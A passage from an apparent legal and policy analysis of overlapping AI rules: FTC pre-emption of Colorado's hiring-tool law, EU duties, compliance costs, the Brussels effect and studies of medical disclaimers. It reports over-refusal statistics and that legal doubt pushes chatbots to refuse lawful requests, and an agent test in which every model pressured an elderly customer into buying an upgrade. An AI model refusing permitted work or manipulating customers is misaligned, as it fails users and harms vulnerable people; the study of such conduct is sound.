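Express pre-emption applies when Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law, as it did for the medical devices in *Riegel*. The FTC Act has no such clause for state AI laws, but Title VII has a narrow one, which displaces state laws that require or permit what Title VII forbids. If a state ordered employers to add points by race, Title VII would displace that order without any need for a theory about deception.

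Impossibility pre-emption applies when a company cannot obey both laws. The Supreme Court made this hard to prove in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963). California required avocados to contain at least 8% oil, while federal rules judged the ripeness of Florida's avocados by picking date and size. The Court held that Florida's growers could obey both laws by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company claimed that federal rules prevented it from giving the stronger warning that state law required. The Court disagreed because the company could have strengthened its label without waiting for permission.

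In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), however, the Court held that a company does not have to stop selling its product to escape a conflict. American courts can therefore find impossibility even where a refusal would satisfy both laws. The Denver vendor could claim that the two laws were incompatible without first withdrawing its tool from Colorado.

Obstacle pre-emption applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal safety rules deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court blocked a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag because the claim would have removed that choice, even though Honda could easily have fitted one.

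### Whether disclosure lets the vendor obey both

Moriarty argues that the FTC has itself ruled out impossibility pre-emption. If a company can avoid deception by disclosing how it steers its model, it can comply with both a law like Colorado's and the federal ban on deception by obeying the state law and disclosing that it does so. That leaves the FTC with obstacle pre-emption.

The argument works well for a hiring tool. The vendor's customer, the Denver firm, signs a contract, reads at least some of the documents and can ask questions. The vendor could put a short statement above every ranking saying that it tests for differences between ethnic groups and leaves out factors that do not predict sales. SB 26-189 already requires the vendor to describe the tool's uses and limitations. If the Denver firm had asked for the change itself, the vendor would have nothing to disclose, because the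 tool would be pursuing the user's own goal.

Disclosure works less well for a chatbot with millions of users. The FTC would not accept a statement hidden in the small print, and it wants the disclosure to change what users expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* takes this to require a prominent and persistent notice that the system puts, for example, compliance with state law above users' expectations of accuracy. Research on privacy policies and licence agreements found that most people ignore standing notices, so the FTC could argue that almost any general notice had failed. A vendor whose retuned model is more accurate also could not honestly use Steptoe's wording, because it would mislead users.

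A vendor that adds points by race would no longer be deceiving the employer if it disclosed the adjustment, but the adjustment would very probably still be unlawful under Title VII. That would be true whatever Colorado required, and neither of the state's acts required such an adjustment.

Moriarty is right about impossibility for hiring tools. A true conflict would arise only if a state law both required a less accurate ranking and forbade the vendor to mention it, and neither of Colorado's acts did either.

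### The FTC's best case

The FTC's concern is more reasonable than its Colorado example suggests. A vendor may face a lawsuit over a ratio of 0.6 but is unlikely to face one over a slightly worse ranking, so it has reason to overcorrect and to keep quiet about it. The Denver firm could hardly notice, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Group A's applicants would not know either. Deception law normally covers hidden changes to products that buyers can't inspect, and fear of state liability is a poor excuse for misleading a customer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the basic claim that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can be deceptive.

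The FTC could build an obstacle argument on this. Congress wanted to stop deception, and a state law that gives companies a strong motive to deceive works against that aim even if it doesn't require them to. *Geier* shows that a state law can be preempted even when a company could obey both it and federal law.

But this only justifies action against a vendor that hides what it did, not displacing the state law, because a vendor can respond to the same pressure honestly. The carmakers' freedom of choice in *Geier* came from a binding federal regulation, whereas Section 5 contains no policy on how to rank job applicants. In *Wyeth* the Court also refused to defer to an agency's mere assertion that state law stood in its way. The strongest objection is that Title VII, which Congress also wrote, puts the same pressure on employers, so it makes little sense to say that pressure to reduce disparate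 impact frustrates the purposes of Congress.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may have doubts too. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson, as Virginia's solicitor general, called obstacle pre-emption "an incoherent doctrine". Under the proposed statement, state law gives way only "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme, which is true of any state law.

### Replies to the FTC

Several civil liberties and civil rights groups asked the FTC to drop the proposal, partly because they disagree with it about what customers expect. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state law, so obeying it can't be deceptive. This is convincing for the applicants, who hardly expect a tool to be free to discriminate against them, but less so for the Denver firm, which may expect the vendor to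 obey the law and still want to know whether doing so made the ranking worse.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) criticizes the FTC's evidence. The FTC cited no case in which a company's attempt to comply with civil rights or AI law had deceived a user, and the only state AI law it named was Colorado's, which had never been in effect. The group also cites surveys in which many people say they distrust AI, to dispute the FTC's assumption that users overwhelmingly trust it. The lack of cases matters more than the surveys, since people can distrust AI in general and still rely on a ranking it gives them.

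It also rejects the idea that changing a biased tool makes it less accurate. It gives the example of a tenant screening tool that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in the same situation, where correcting the tool improves the results. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. For the Denver firm, an accurate ranking could mean one that matches its past hiring decisions or one that predicts sales, and these may put different people at the top. The vendor has to choose one of these meanings before anyone can judge whether a change makes the ranking less accurate.

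In its reply, the ACLU accepts that the First Amendment protects choices about what a chatbot may write, because they are editorial decisions. But it argues that selecting job applicants is conduct, which governments may regulate. It cites *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. It also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a man pursue disparate impact claims against Workday, a software company, after he was rejected from more than a hundred jobs that used its screening tools. So a vendor may be liable under federal law for a ranking with a disparate impact, even if Colorado repeals all its own rules.

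This distinction does more to protect Colorado's law than to restrain the FTC. If the ranking is conduct, the First Amendment gives the vendor little protection against either the state law or the FTC, and the FTC can already pursue misleading claims about hiring tools. The ACLU wants it to, and once asked it to investigate Aon Consulting's marketing of hiring tests.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects on broader grounds in a joint comment. It argues that the FTC would be judging which outputs are accurate enough, which the First Amendment forbids, and that required disclaimers would make this worse. It also says that the proposed statement goes beyond Section 5 and is vague enough to let officials pressure AI companies informally. The constitutional objection is stronger for a chatbot's answer about history than for a ranking of sales applicants, but the vagueness objection applies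 to both. A vendor can't tell from the proposed statement when a change that civil rights law encourages becomes an "unexpected" objective.

EPIC goes further and argues that a biased ranking may itself breach Section 5 as an unfair practice, because rejected applicants suffer a substantial injury, they can't avoid it since they don't choose the tool, and little outweighs it. The FTC used similar reasoning in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In April 2024 the agency also joined the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), which warned that automated systems can produce unlawful discrimination. Section 5 has not changed since then, but a vendor would now face more risk from the FTC for quietly changing its ranking and less for leaving it at 50 and 30.

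Free-market groups also commented on the proposal, including the R Street Institute in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), by Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer. The Cato Institute shares the FTC's worry that state laws force AI companies to carry or censor speech, but it urges the agency to use its Section 5 powers with restraint and prefers educating users to regulating accuracy. The proposal thus draws criticism from organisations that would welcome fewer state AI laws. If a company did raise pre-emption against Colorado, other states would probably support Colorado in court, because the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's.

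### Hiring tools in the European Union

If the vendor sold the same tool to a firm in Hamburg, EU law would require it to address bias and disclose accuracy. The tool would be high-risk under the AI Act because it profiles people for hiring. Once the high-risk duties apply, from December 2027, the vendor must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to prevent and reduce them. It must also state the tool's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups. A vendor that retuned the model and lost some accuracy would therefore have to report the new figure. Moriarty thinks a similar combination of reducing bias and disclosing accuracy is possible in the United States.

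Neither the AI Act nor EU equality law sets a target like the four-fifths guideline. Under EU equality law, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group or one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. A national court would have to decide whether 50 against 30 is enough of a disadvantage, and whether predicting sales justifies it.

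Adding points for one group is risky in Europe too. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not allow a Swedish rule for university posts that favoured a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one of the other sex. An automatic bonus that lifts ten weaker candidates above stronger ones looks very similar.

As the deployer, the Hamburg firm must itself tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them, and a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. The GDPR may add a further right. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the ranking may count as the decision if the firm's recruiters almost always follow it. The firm would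 then need a legal basis for automated decisions, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would usually have to let a rejected applicant contest the result and have a human review it.

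## Complying with several regimes by following the strictest rule

A company that offers one chatbot in many countries could find the strictest rule on each question and follow it everywhere. This works in some of the seven cases but not others, depending on how the rules fit together.

### Permitted answers as sets

For any request, each regime permits some answers and forbids others. An answer can be a refusal, and it includes whatever comes with the reply, such as a notice or an alert to a parent. If P₁ is the set of answers the first regime permits, P₂ the set the second permits, and so on, then the company may give any answer in P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ, the set of answers that every regime permits. A new regime can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but it cannot enlarge it unless it displaces an older rule.

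Some invented rules about deleting chat logs show the possible results:

- Nested sets: one rule requires deletion within three months and another within a year. Anyone who obeys the three-month rule also obeys the other, so it is the strictest and obeying it is enough.
- Partly overlapping sets: one rule requires the company to keep logs for at least six months, and another requires deletion within a year. Neither is stricter, and the company must delete between the sixth and the twelfth month.
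- No common answer: one rule requires the company to keep logs for six months and another requires deletion within three. The company must leave the market or break a rule.

When sets of rules partly overlap, the company has to combine them, and the result can be stricter than any single regulator wanted. The law professor Anu Bradford made this point in *Exporting Standards* (2014) about companies that can't separate their markets.

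| Case | How the sets fit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised image | Nested | Nobody can publish a picture that the tool never made, so refusing to make it also satisfies the rules on publishing |
| Epilepsy drug dose | Partly overlapping | General information and a referral to the prescriber satisfy every rule, and so does a refusal |
| Distressed teenager | Partly overlapping, and a refusal lies outside | The reply needs a crisis line but must stop short of therapy |
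| Pension | Large overlap | In the FCA's view, an unlicensed chatbot needs no permission even for a personal recommendation |
| Vacuum cleaner | Partly overlapping | The company must combine the notices, because none of them covers the rest |
| False statement about a person | Nearly nested | An answer accurate enough for the GDPR is very unlikely to be defamatory |
| Ranking of applicants | Partly overlapping | Dropping a factor that doesn't predict sales satisfies every rule, and disclosure allows more |

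The company has a lawful option in all seven cases, although the FTC fears that it might not in the last one. Nannini and colleagues describe a case where a single law comes close to leaving no lawful option. They concluded in April 2026 that a high-risk AI agent cannot meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Rewording its answers would not help, so the provider would have to change the agent or, once the high-risk duties apply, keep it off the EU market.

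Following the strictest rule protects users only as well as that rule does. In the pension case, for example, Helen can lose money because of an answer that every regime permits.

The limits of what each regime permits are also unclear, because courts have not ruled on most of these questions. Suppose a company's lawyers are 90% sure that an answer is lawful under each of five regimes. If their doubts are independent, they can be only 59% sure that it is lawful under all five. Refusing is usually safer, so this uncertainty encourages refusals even when a useful answer is probably lawful.

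### One policy or several

If a company uses one worldwide policy, every answer must satisfy every country's rules, so one country's strict rule can block an answer for everyone. An answer only has to satisfy the rules that apply to the person who receives it if the company makes separate versions for different countries. The company can then obey two countries' rules even when no single answer would satisfy both. Separate versions don't help when two rules apply to the same answer in the same place, as federal and Colorado law do in Denver.

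Separating users by place is easiest because an internet address or payment card usually reveals the country, though people travel or disguise their location. Separating them by age is harder, as the disputes over age checks show. Separating answers by topic requires software that detects when a conversation about job interviews turns into one about epilepsy medicine.

The company also has more versions to test. Three regions, two age groups and four sensitive topics give 24 combinations, and it has to test them all again whenever it replaces the model.

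### A cost example

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and the law forbids it to answer certain health questions for one million of them. The company can refuse those questions for everybody or run two versions. The example uses these invented figures:

- Each version costs €3 million a year to build, review and test.
- The company loses €0.50 a year for each user whom it needlessly refuses.
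- It faces an expected penalty of €50 for each protected user who gets the unrestricted version, for example a 1% chance of paying €5,000.

| Choice | Versions | Needless refusals | Expected penalties | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version for everyone | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Two versions by country, 2% of each group misjudged | 6.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 7.09 |
| Two versions by age, 10% of each group misjudged | 6.0 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 11.45 |
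| Two versions by age, doubtful users treated as minors | 6.0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 7.18 |

The last row is for a hypothetical system that misses only 1% of minors but mistakes 15% of adults for minors. It makes more mistakes overall than the system in the row above, but its mistakes cost much less in total, because treating an adult as a minor costs less than failing to protect a child. Giving everyone the unrestricted version would cost €53 million.

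The best choice also depends on the company's size, and a small company has more reason to follow the strictest rule everywhere. With 100 million users in the same proportions, the strict version for everyone would cost €48 million and separate versions by country €16.9 million. With one million users, the strict version would cost €3.45 million and separate versions about €6.1 million.

Another option is to withdraw from the strict country, which saves the €3 million for the second version. This makes financial sense if each of the million users there brings in less than about €3 a year.

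Real fines aren't strictly proportional to the number of mistakes. Because the EU's maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover, a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can still face a large fine for errors about a small group of Europeans. This makes giving everyone the strict version more attractive than the example suggests.

### Why strict rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel named the spread of strict rules from a large market to its neighbours the "California effect". In an interview broadcast by Arizona Public Radio (2022), he explained that companies that don't want separate products for California "might as well just make them according to California's standards". The effect depends on a large market having strict rules and on one product being cheaper to make than two. Companies that already meet the strict rules can then lobby for similar rules elsewhere.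 In the 1970s, German carmakers asked the European Commission for stricter emission rules because they already had to meet California's.

Bradford applied the idea to the EU and called the result the Brussels effect. She argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world only if five conditions hold:

- Its market is so large that companies can't easily give it up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce rules.
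- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules concern something that can't move away, such as consumers, whereas capital can.
- Companies find it impossible or too expensive to treat that market separately.

Bradford's fifth condition, non-divisibility, separates the products that follow EU rules worldwide from those that don't. A merger is legally indivisible because two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Dow Chemical found it too costly to make different products for different markets, so it applied the EU's chemicals rules to its entire production. Film distributors, by contrast, put region codes on DVDs and sold different versions in different places. In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) added that some companies could separate their markets but keep one standard for the sake of their reputation.

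A company can add an instruction or a filter to a chatbot for one country at little cost, so that country's rules about outputs should have little effect elsewhere. It can't cheaply train a separate model for each country, so rules about training data should spread more, unless the company prefers to keep the model out of the country with the strict rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, large enough to make the Brussels effect plausible. They thought a company might be able to offer its compliant version worldwide fairly cheaply, since software costs little to copy. But the cost of human oversight could rise with every additional user, as the cost of content moderation does for social networks.

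Evidence for the older theory is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence that developing countries tend to tighten their emission standards when they export cars to countries with stricter ones. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied industry spending on pollution reduction in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. Both results fit Bradford's fifth condition, since a carmaker wants one design for all its buyers, while a factory in Ohio can run differently from one in California.

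It is too early to judge the AI Act's influence abroad. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues from the AI market and the Act's contents that the theory of the Brussels effect may overestimate it. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, some American companies have redesigned only their European services. The article also cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies as evidence that the Act already has effects worldwide. But the analysis counts companies that mention the Act in their disclosures, which is much weaker evidence than changes to their products outside Europe.

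### What AI companies have chosen

OpenAI's usage policies since October 2025 look like a strict worldwide rule because they forbid "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. ChatGPT still answers such questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported, although some users had concluded that it would stop. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* reads the change as an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes Google's and Anthropic's disclaimers similarly.

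The policy therefore restricts what users may do with ChatGPT but leaves its answers largely unchanged. Like the disclaimers on health answers, it helps more under device law than under licensing law. A company also can't easily claim it did not foresee a use that its terms forbid but its product readily helps with.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires businesses that build on Claude to have a qualified professional review its recommendations, and to disclose that AI is involved, when they advise consumers on matters such as health, law, finance, jobs or housing. These duties resemble the AI Act's human oversight and transparency rules, but they also apply in countries without such a law.

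Companies have also withheld products from places with strict rules, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Health. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law on training with personal data. Images, audio and live video faced more difficulty than text.

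Rules about training thus affected the whole model, as non-divisibility predicts, but the companies sometimes kept the model out of Europe instead of applying European rules everywhere. The delays rarely kept Europe from the best model at the time. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late, although developers there could use it immediately. The causes are less certain than the delays, because the researchers inferred them from public sources, and a company that dislikes a law has reason to blame it. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period.

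*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to weigh such delays when they design rules. The delays seem to have eased, since no public release in the first five months of 2026 came late to the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be the greater obstacle, after export controls led Anthropic to pull two models.

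Some restrictions apply to particular topics. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections and described this as a precaution. Refusing such questions takes little legal work because the company doesn't have to find out what each country's election law permits.

OpenAI's age prediction sorts users by age, much like the approach in the last row of the cost example. In September 2025, the company announced that it would give people the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it was unsure of their age, and that adults could then prove their age. Companies that bar minors from open-ended chats, as Character.AI and Anthropic do, still have to identify which users are minors.

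### Needless refusals

When a model declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%.

In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, OR-Bench, with 80,000 such prompts. The models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. Most companies had apparently made their models safer in ways that also led to needless refusals.

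Newer systems show that an AI can follow strict rules with much less loss of helpfulness. In January 2025 Anthropic reported on filters that check both questions and answers for dangerous weapons information. On a set of synthetic attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. In August 2025 OpenAI described training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. This approach suits rules that partly overlap, where the best answer is often a limited one, such as the general explanation of how doctors withdraw lamotrigine.

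These tests check whether a question was harmless but not whether the law allowed an answer, so they would miss most of what people lose when an AI follows the strictest rule. For example, XSTest would not include a request for a personal pension recommendation that is lawful in one country and unlawful in another, because the request doesn't sound dangerous. The tests also don't count people who get an answer too cautious to be useful.

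### Checking answers against the law

Software that could reliably tell which answers each regime permits would let a company refuse less often. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a checker in *Safety Compliance*. They had the AI model DeepSeek-V3.1 write 1,684 short cases from the text of the AI Act and 1,012 from the GDPR, half lawful and half unlawful. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on half the cases and tested it on the rest.

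| Checker | AI Act cases right | GDPR cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, an existing safety filter | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the cases | 59% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 67% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a general safety filter was useless as a legal checker. The training helped, but DeepSeek-V3.1's score casts doubt on the test itself. The model disagreed with about four in ten of the verdicts it had written, so many of its cases probably have doubtful answers. Three doctoral students rated samples of the cases highly, but for plausibility and fit with the law.

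Even the best score is too low for filtering live answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 1% of them unlawful, and the trained checker correctly classifies 77% of the lawful answers and 77% of the unlawful ones. It would catch 7,700 unlawful answers and wrongly block almost 228,000 lawful ones. Larger and newer models would surely do better, but a checker must be very accurate to reduce needless refusals at all.

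In *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance with EU law* (2026), the Aithos Foundation tested 12 models as agents in ten simulated jobs that they could complete only by breaking a provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. In one, the agent had instructions to sell upgrades, and a worried elderly customer asked about routine notifications from her device. Every model pressed her to buy an upgrade. The models obeyed the law in 7% to 54% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. MolTrust (2026), a company blog, reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached 63% by 8 June.

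These figures don't measure how often agents break the law in ordinary use, because the simulated user pushed each agent towards the breach and could read its private reasoning, and nobody had told the agents to obey the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* instead gives agents harmless requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The Aithos results still matter for a company that relies on its model's knowledge of the law, because a business customer's instructions can easily lead to a breach that nobody intended.

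Developers can also use online checkers that ask about a planned system and report which duties apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including one run by the European Commission. The researchers tested the eight that use questionnaires on six invented systems, including a tool for screening CVs and an email spam filter. The checkers covered risk classes fairly well and duties on data quality and cybersecurity less well. Many reports did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which decides most of the duties. The researchers consider the checkers useful only for early orientation and warn that they may create a false sense of compliance.

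A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, or follow the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and reuse much of that work in Europe. But *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that neither amounts to conformity with the AI Act. A company will be legally presumed to comply only if it follows the EU's own harmonised standards, once the EU adopts them, and that presumption will cover the AI Act's requirements but not the GDPR or consumer law.

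## Whether stacked rules make answers safer or protect large firms

Separate versions, legal checks and certificates all cost money. Supporters of overlapping rules argue that people get safer answers in return, because one rule covers what another leaves out. Critics reply that the rules mainly protect the largest AI companies, which can afford lawyers that a start-up can't. Both claims may be true. If strict rules drove the most careless chatbots off the market, answers would become safer and the large companies would gain users.

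Stacked rules would appear to make answers safer if harmful answers fell among people covered by an additional rule, compared with similar people it doesn't cover. The test needs an additional rule because the question is what a second or fifth set of rules adds to the first. Compliance spending and the number of notices on the screen would not count as evidence of safety. The claim that stacked rules protect large firms would be supported if, after a rule took effect, small companies left a market or stayed out of it, and large companies' share grew faster than before and stayed higher.

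### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of overlap in 1969. His article opens with a pilot who landed safely despite a rudder problem because he could use other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system" and that this makes it reliable. He thought redundancy made organisations reliable too. In an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected", he wrote in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

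Suppose each regulator overlooks 30% of dangerous chatbots. If they do so for unrelated reasons, two regulators will both miss 9% of them, and three will all miss 2.7%.

In practice, the reasons different regulators miss the same chatbot are often related. A company that stays outside device law by declaring no medical purpose also escapes the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices, so the AI Act is no backup in that case. California's licensing law is a better backup because it depends much less on what the company declared. If 10% of dangerous chatbots escape every regulator for one shared reason, such as outsiders being unable to read the conversations, adding regulators won't bring the share missed below 10%.

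Overlapping rules also spread risk when nobody knows which rule will work. *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) makes this argument about finance. If crisis referrals alone do not keep a teenager safe, as may have happened with Adam Raine, product liability law still gives the company a reason to improve the rest of the conversation.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Freeman and Rossi accept that overlap can bring specialist expertise, accountability and useful competition between agencies. But they avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests that agencies duplicate each other's work. They quote President Obama's joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. The laws on the Grok images divide the work similarly, since some apply to making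 a picture and others to publishing or removing it. Such rules can't replace one another, so the agencies have to coordinate to avoid leaving gaps.

Overlap can also stop a company from choosing the weakest regulator. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, suggest that Congress should have considered more overlap between bank regulators for this reason. Something similar happened in European data protection. Google's lead authority under the GDPR is Ireland's, but in December 2020 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. It could do this because it relied on the EU's separate ePrivacy rules, which have no lead authority.

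### Regulators that wait for one another

Shared responsibility can also make each regulator less likely to act. An investigation takes staff and money, while every regulator benefits if any one of them stops the harm. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, a term the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985.

Suppose that stopping a harmful chatbot is worth 1 to each regulator, that investigating it reduces the investigator's payoff by 0.3, and that no regulator knows what the others will do. A single regulator always investigates. With several, each is indifferent between investigating and staying idle when the probability that all the others stay idle is 0.3. If each of n regulators stays idle with probability q, then qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.3, and the probability that nobody investigates is qⁿ.

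| Regulators | All miss the chatbot, if each independently overlooks 30% | Nobody investigates, if each hopes another will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 22% |

The last column overstates the danger, because real regulators can talk to each other and newspapers blame those that do nothing. Still, the two models explain why adding regulators may help in one field and hurt in another.

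The AI cases give mixed evidence. After the Grok scandal began, the European Commission, Ofcom and the Irish data protection authority all opened cases within about two months, so none waited for the others. But Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT's murder story went from Norway to Ireland and was still pending after twenty months. Staff shortages may explain such delays better than strategy does. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites a survey in which 21 of 30 European data protection authorities said they had too few resources.

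### Medical disclaimers, 2022 to 2025

Medical disclaimers almost disappeared from some AI answers even though several sets of rules applied to those answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) assembled 500 questions from common online health searches, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. They asked every model each question three times and counted the answers in which the model said it was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

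| Model's release year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models from five companies | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, and most of the 2024 figure comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. People like Bowen Wan, who asked about reducing an epilepsy drug, never had much protection either. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions.

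The researchers also showed the models 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin) and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms and 69% of chest X-rays, and the simple average for the four models from 2025 is about 10%.

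The study can't show whether the new chatbot laws work, because the researchers ran all their tests between February and April 2025, before California's chatbot rules and the AI Act's transparency duties applied. They also reached the models through the interface for developers, so they would not have seen a standing warning under the chat window. The tests do show that device law, licensing law, consumer law and product liability together did not keep disclaimers in the answers. That is not very surprising, since a disclaimer helps a company under several of these laws but none plainly requires one in each answer.

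Later, narrower studies found many more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested AI on low back pain, found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a disclaimer in every text answer but in none of their answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, but Sharma and colleagues found none when they showed mammograms to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which also counted advice to see a professional, found disclaimers in 1.3% to 77.3% of answers, depending on the model and the prompt. The near-disappearance of disclaimers is therefore a result for one set of questions, one definition of a disclaimer and one way of accessing the models.

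Disclaimers are also a poor measure of safety. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the models on ten invented eye emergencies. DeepSeek R1's answers were hardly more likely to be harmful in the cases where it gave the most disclaimers, so a disclaimer gave users little indication of when to be careful. Sharma and colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. They consider this dangerous because users may trust a fluent answer too much. But the study didn't measure harm, and users of the more accurate models may have been safer overall if those models made fewer mistakes.

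### Testing the new chatbot laws

A direct test would measure harmful answers before and after a law. Several designs are possible, and they differ in what they can show.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One test of several products, as when Spotlight PA asked ten companion sites for a doctor | Whether a failure still happens | Whether a law made it rarer |
| Models of different ages, tested at the same time, as in the disclaimer study | How behaviour changed between releases | Why it changed |
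| One product, tested before and after a law takes effect | Whether its answers changed around that date | Whether the law or a new model caused the change |
| The same, with a comparison state that has no such law | The law's effect, if the company treats the two states differently | The effect of a law that the company follows everywhere |

New York's new rules for minors take effect on 1 January 2027, adding to its 2025 companion law, so testers could measure what an additional set of rules achieves. In December 2026, they could send the same scripted messages, written as a 15-year-old would write them, from New York and from a state without such rules, then repeat the test two months later. They would need about 430 conversations in each round to detect a fall in harmful replies from 10% to 5%, and more to be sure that New York had improved more than the other state.

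Companies that follow the strictest rule everywhere would complicate even this design. If a company gave every American teenager the New York version, the law would have worked across the country, but the comparison would show no difference between the states.

The figures that companies must report will not settle the matter either. As passed in 2025, California's SB 243 requires companies, from July 2027, to report how often they referred users to a crisis service. A rising number could mean that the software has become better at spotting danger, that more users are in danger, or that the chatbot has more users.

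### Fixed costs

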